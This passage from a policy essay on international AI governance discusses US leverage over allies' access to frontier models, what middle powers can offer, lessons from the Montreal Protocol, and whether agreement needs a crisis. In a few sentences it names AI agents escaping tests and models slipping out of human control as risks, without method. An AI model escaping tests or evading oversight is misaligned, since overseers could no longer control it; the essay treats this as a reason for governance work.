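How long this can last depends partly on how the two governments see AI. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out that a government that sees advanced AI as a decisive military resource will guard its systems closely and limit what third countries receive. The declaration on AI supply chains that the United States and nine other countries signed in November, which Beijing called exclusive, is a small sign of movement in that direction.

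Each bloc offers its members something valuable soon, while the benefits of the Call for Control are distant and uncertain, so a cautious finance ministry could easily give the blocs priority. But neither bloc is a substitute for a safety framework. A secure supply of chips does not prevent an agent from escaping a test, and a seat in a standards body does not give a government access to a closed American model.

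### Access to American models

In June 2026 the United States showed that it could cut off its allies' access to AI models they had come to rely on. Anthropic had just given governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis (Winter-Levy, 2026), reports that less than two weeks later Washington ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. Washington also stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. It later lifted the restrictions on both companies.

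G7 leaders met in Évian days after the Anthropic order. Japan Today reported that they discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected countries or companies use advanced American models to strengthen their cyber defences. President Macron argued that wider access was in Washington's interest, since nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment.

His argument implies a limit on how often the United States can use this leverage. A customer that has been cut off once has a reason to keep an alternative ready, and open-weight models were on average only about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026. That delay is tolerable for ordinary office work, but it could be serious for a bank trying to find its own software flaws before attackers do, especially if the attackers had a closed model. The threat of a cutoff is therefore strongest in cybersecurity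 and would become stronger generally if the gap widened. Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes America's chance to shape how frontier AI spreads as narrow and probably shrinking.

The United States could use the same leverage to support a safety framework by offering access to governments that test models, report incidents and keep dangerous systems secure. That would give middle powers an immediate reason to join, which the existing proposals lack. In June, however, leaders discussed the scheme as a way round American restrictions and a defence against rivals such as China. If the United States chose partners for their loyalty instead of their safety practices, allies would be more reluctant to sign anything it disliked.

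### What middle powers can offer or withhold

Winter-Levy and his colleagues think a middle power's best strategy depends on how fast AI progresses and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives such as open models. Combining fast or slow progress with a large or small gap gives four scenarios: Chokepoint World (fast progress and a large gap), Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

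In Chokepoint World, a few companies use enormous amounts of computing power to build systems that others cannot copy, and the United States has the means and the motive to restrict access to them. A country with no control over any part of the supply chain would have to accept whatever access it was given. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan would be in a better position because of their lithography machines, memory and chip factories.

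A small gap between leading and open models gives middle powers much more freedom. They can run a cheap model that is nearly as good, so losing access to the leading ones would do them little harm, and they can sign a framework that Washington opposes. But a small gap also means that dangerous capabilities reach open models within months, so controls on a few leading companies achieve less and the framework is harder to enforce.

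A position like that of the Dutch company ASML takes decades to build, so governments have time to invest in one only if AI progress is slow. If it is fast, they have to bargain with what they already own.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four approaches, including specialising in one part of the supply chain and aligning with a superpower. Leicht, in *A roadmap for AI middle powers*, also sees control of bottlenecks as the most promising source of influence. But bottlenecks are hard to use for safety. If the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines, chip factories could keep using the ones they have, so the next generation of models would hardly be affected. American suppliers could also retaliate by withholding parts. South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for their defence, so neither could credibly threaten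 to withhold chips from American developers.

Forethought, a research group, suggests a friendlier bargain, in which democratic middle powers help the United States beat China and secure continued access to frontier AI in return. This is a sensible way to protect a country's interests in a race, but the leverage lasts only while the race continues. A government whose influence comes from helping one side would lose some of it if the two sides agreed to slow down, so it has a reason to be half-hearted about a framework.

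Middle powers have more to gain from offering things that both Washington and Beijing need. Britain can test models. Kazakhstan and the Gulf states can provide sites and electricity for data centres, on condition that the owner accepts inspections. Kenya can report incidents that an American developer would otherwise miss. None of this would force either government to slow down, but it would create procedures that they could adopt later.

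### The Montreal Protocol as a model

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the most successful treaty designed to secure participation. Every UN member now belongs to it.

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals could enter into force only after at least 11 states, accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals in 1986, had ratified it. Early members therefore didn't have to accept limits while most of the world carried on. Members also had to stop importing the chemicals, and later some products that contained them, from non-members that couldn't show they were complying anyway. Poorer countries received ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund that helped them pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

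The trade rule and the entry condition solve different problems. In the 8% column of the invented example, a state gains 4 by racing while the other paces, and a trade penalty of 5 would wipe out that gain. Each state would still race if it expected the other to, because −13 (the old −8 minus the penalty) is better than −18. The penalty therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust game, in which each state will pace only if it expects the other to. The entry condition provides that assurance, because neither state is bound until both are.

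Negotiators could easily write an entry-into-force condition for an AI agreement, but choosing its terms would be awkward. If the condition were based on computing power, the Montreal Protocol's two-thirds threshold would make ratification necessary for the United States, which has about 72% of the world's capacity, but not for China, which has about 10%. Only a threshold above 90% would make both countries necessary. Negotiators could name the two countries instead, but each would then have a veto. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty lists 44 states that must ratify it, and it has still not entered into force.

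Trade rules are harder to enforce for AI models than for physical goods such as refrigerators, because a foreign company can use a model over the internet and anyone can copy published weights. The rules would work better for chips and data centres, which are physical and expensive. However, the United States is the country best placed to restrict the chip trade. It could use such rules to bring other countries into an agreement, but no other country is in a position to do the same to the United States.

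The EU and the Call for Control's other signatories gain somewhat more influence by jointly threatening to exclude developers from their markets. But companies might follow the rules for products sold there while continuing to develop more dangerous systems internally, so market rules are badly suited to limiting training, though they work well for requiring tests before release.

Circumstances also favoured the ozone treaty. Companies could develop substitutes for the chemicals, and DuPont, the largest American producer, expected to sell them. The American government wanted a treaty and expected the benefits to exceed the costs. The most capable AI systems have no proven safe substitute, and the American government opposes a global regulator. The protocol's designers made it costly to stay out of an agreement that the leading producer already supported. Their methods could help bring in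 India, Indonesia or the Gulf states if the United States and China reached a deal, but they are unlikely to produce that deal.

The fund is easier to copy, and the Call for Control lacks one. A fund that paid for testers and computing time in countries that joined would give them an alternative to the offers from Pax Silica and WAICO.

### Whether agreement needs a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that rapid progress on governance may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. According to the paper, the United States has no incentive to constrain an industry it dominates, and rivals cannot trust each other to limit military uses. A crisis could be AI failures that freeze financial markets, autonomous weapons that provoke a deadly response, or a model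 that turns out to be under much less human control than people had assumed.

A Chatham House paper argues that crises seldom produce new mechanisms. More often, governments quickly put existing ones into operation. The paper therefore recommends preparing draft treaties, diplomatic back-channels and links between technical experts before a crisis.

Nuclear history supports this well. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union was slow to tell its neighbours. Five months later, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which the Soviet Union signed. They moved this fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on the subject the year before. The ozone treaty followed a similar course. Governments had agreed a general convention in March 1985, two months before scientists reported the hole in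 the ozone layer over Antarctica. In that case the alarm came from a measurement rather than a catastrophe.

The COVID-19 pandemic is a reason not to rely on a crisis to bring governments to agreement. Millions of people died, yet members of the World Health Organization did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began. They left the difficult rules on sharing samples and vaccines for later negotiations, and the United States had already decided to leave the organisation.

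The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was a small test of the argument that a crisis would lead governments to an agreement. Within four months, leaders had launched two joint appeals, and the United States and China had agreed on an incident channel, but none of them had accepted a binding limit. Supporters can say the breach did too little damage to change much. That may be true, but it makes the argument hard to disprove, because any crisis that fails to produce an agreement can be called too small.

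A serious incident would make governments believe the risk was higher. In the invented example, that moves them from the 8% column to the 20% column, where each would pace if it were sure the other would too. The incident wouldn't give them that assurance, and could destroy any they had if one side suspected an attack. A government has reason to slow down after an accident in its own laboratory, but to speed up after what looks like a strike by a rival's agents.

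Waiting is also a poor plan if the first severe loss of control is irreversible. Governments that take the crisis argument seriously should define an incident together, test a channel for reporting one and draft a text before a crisis happens. AISI's proposed standards and the American and Chinese incident channel would both help with this, even if neither leads to an agreement in calmer times.
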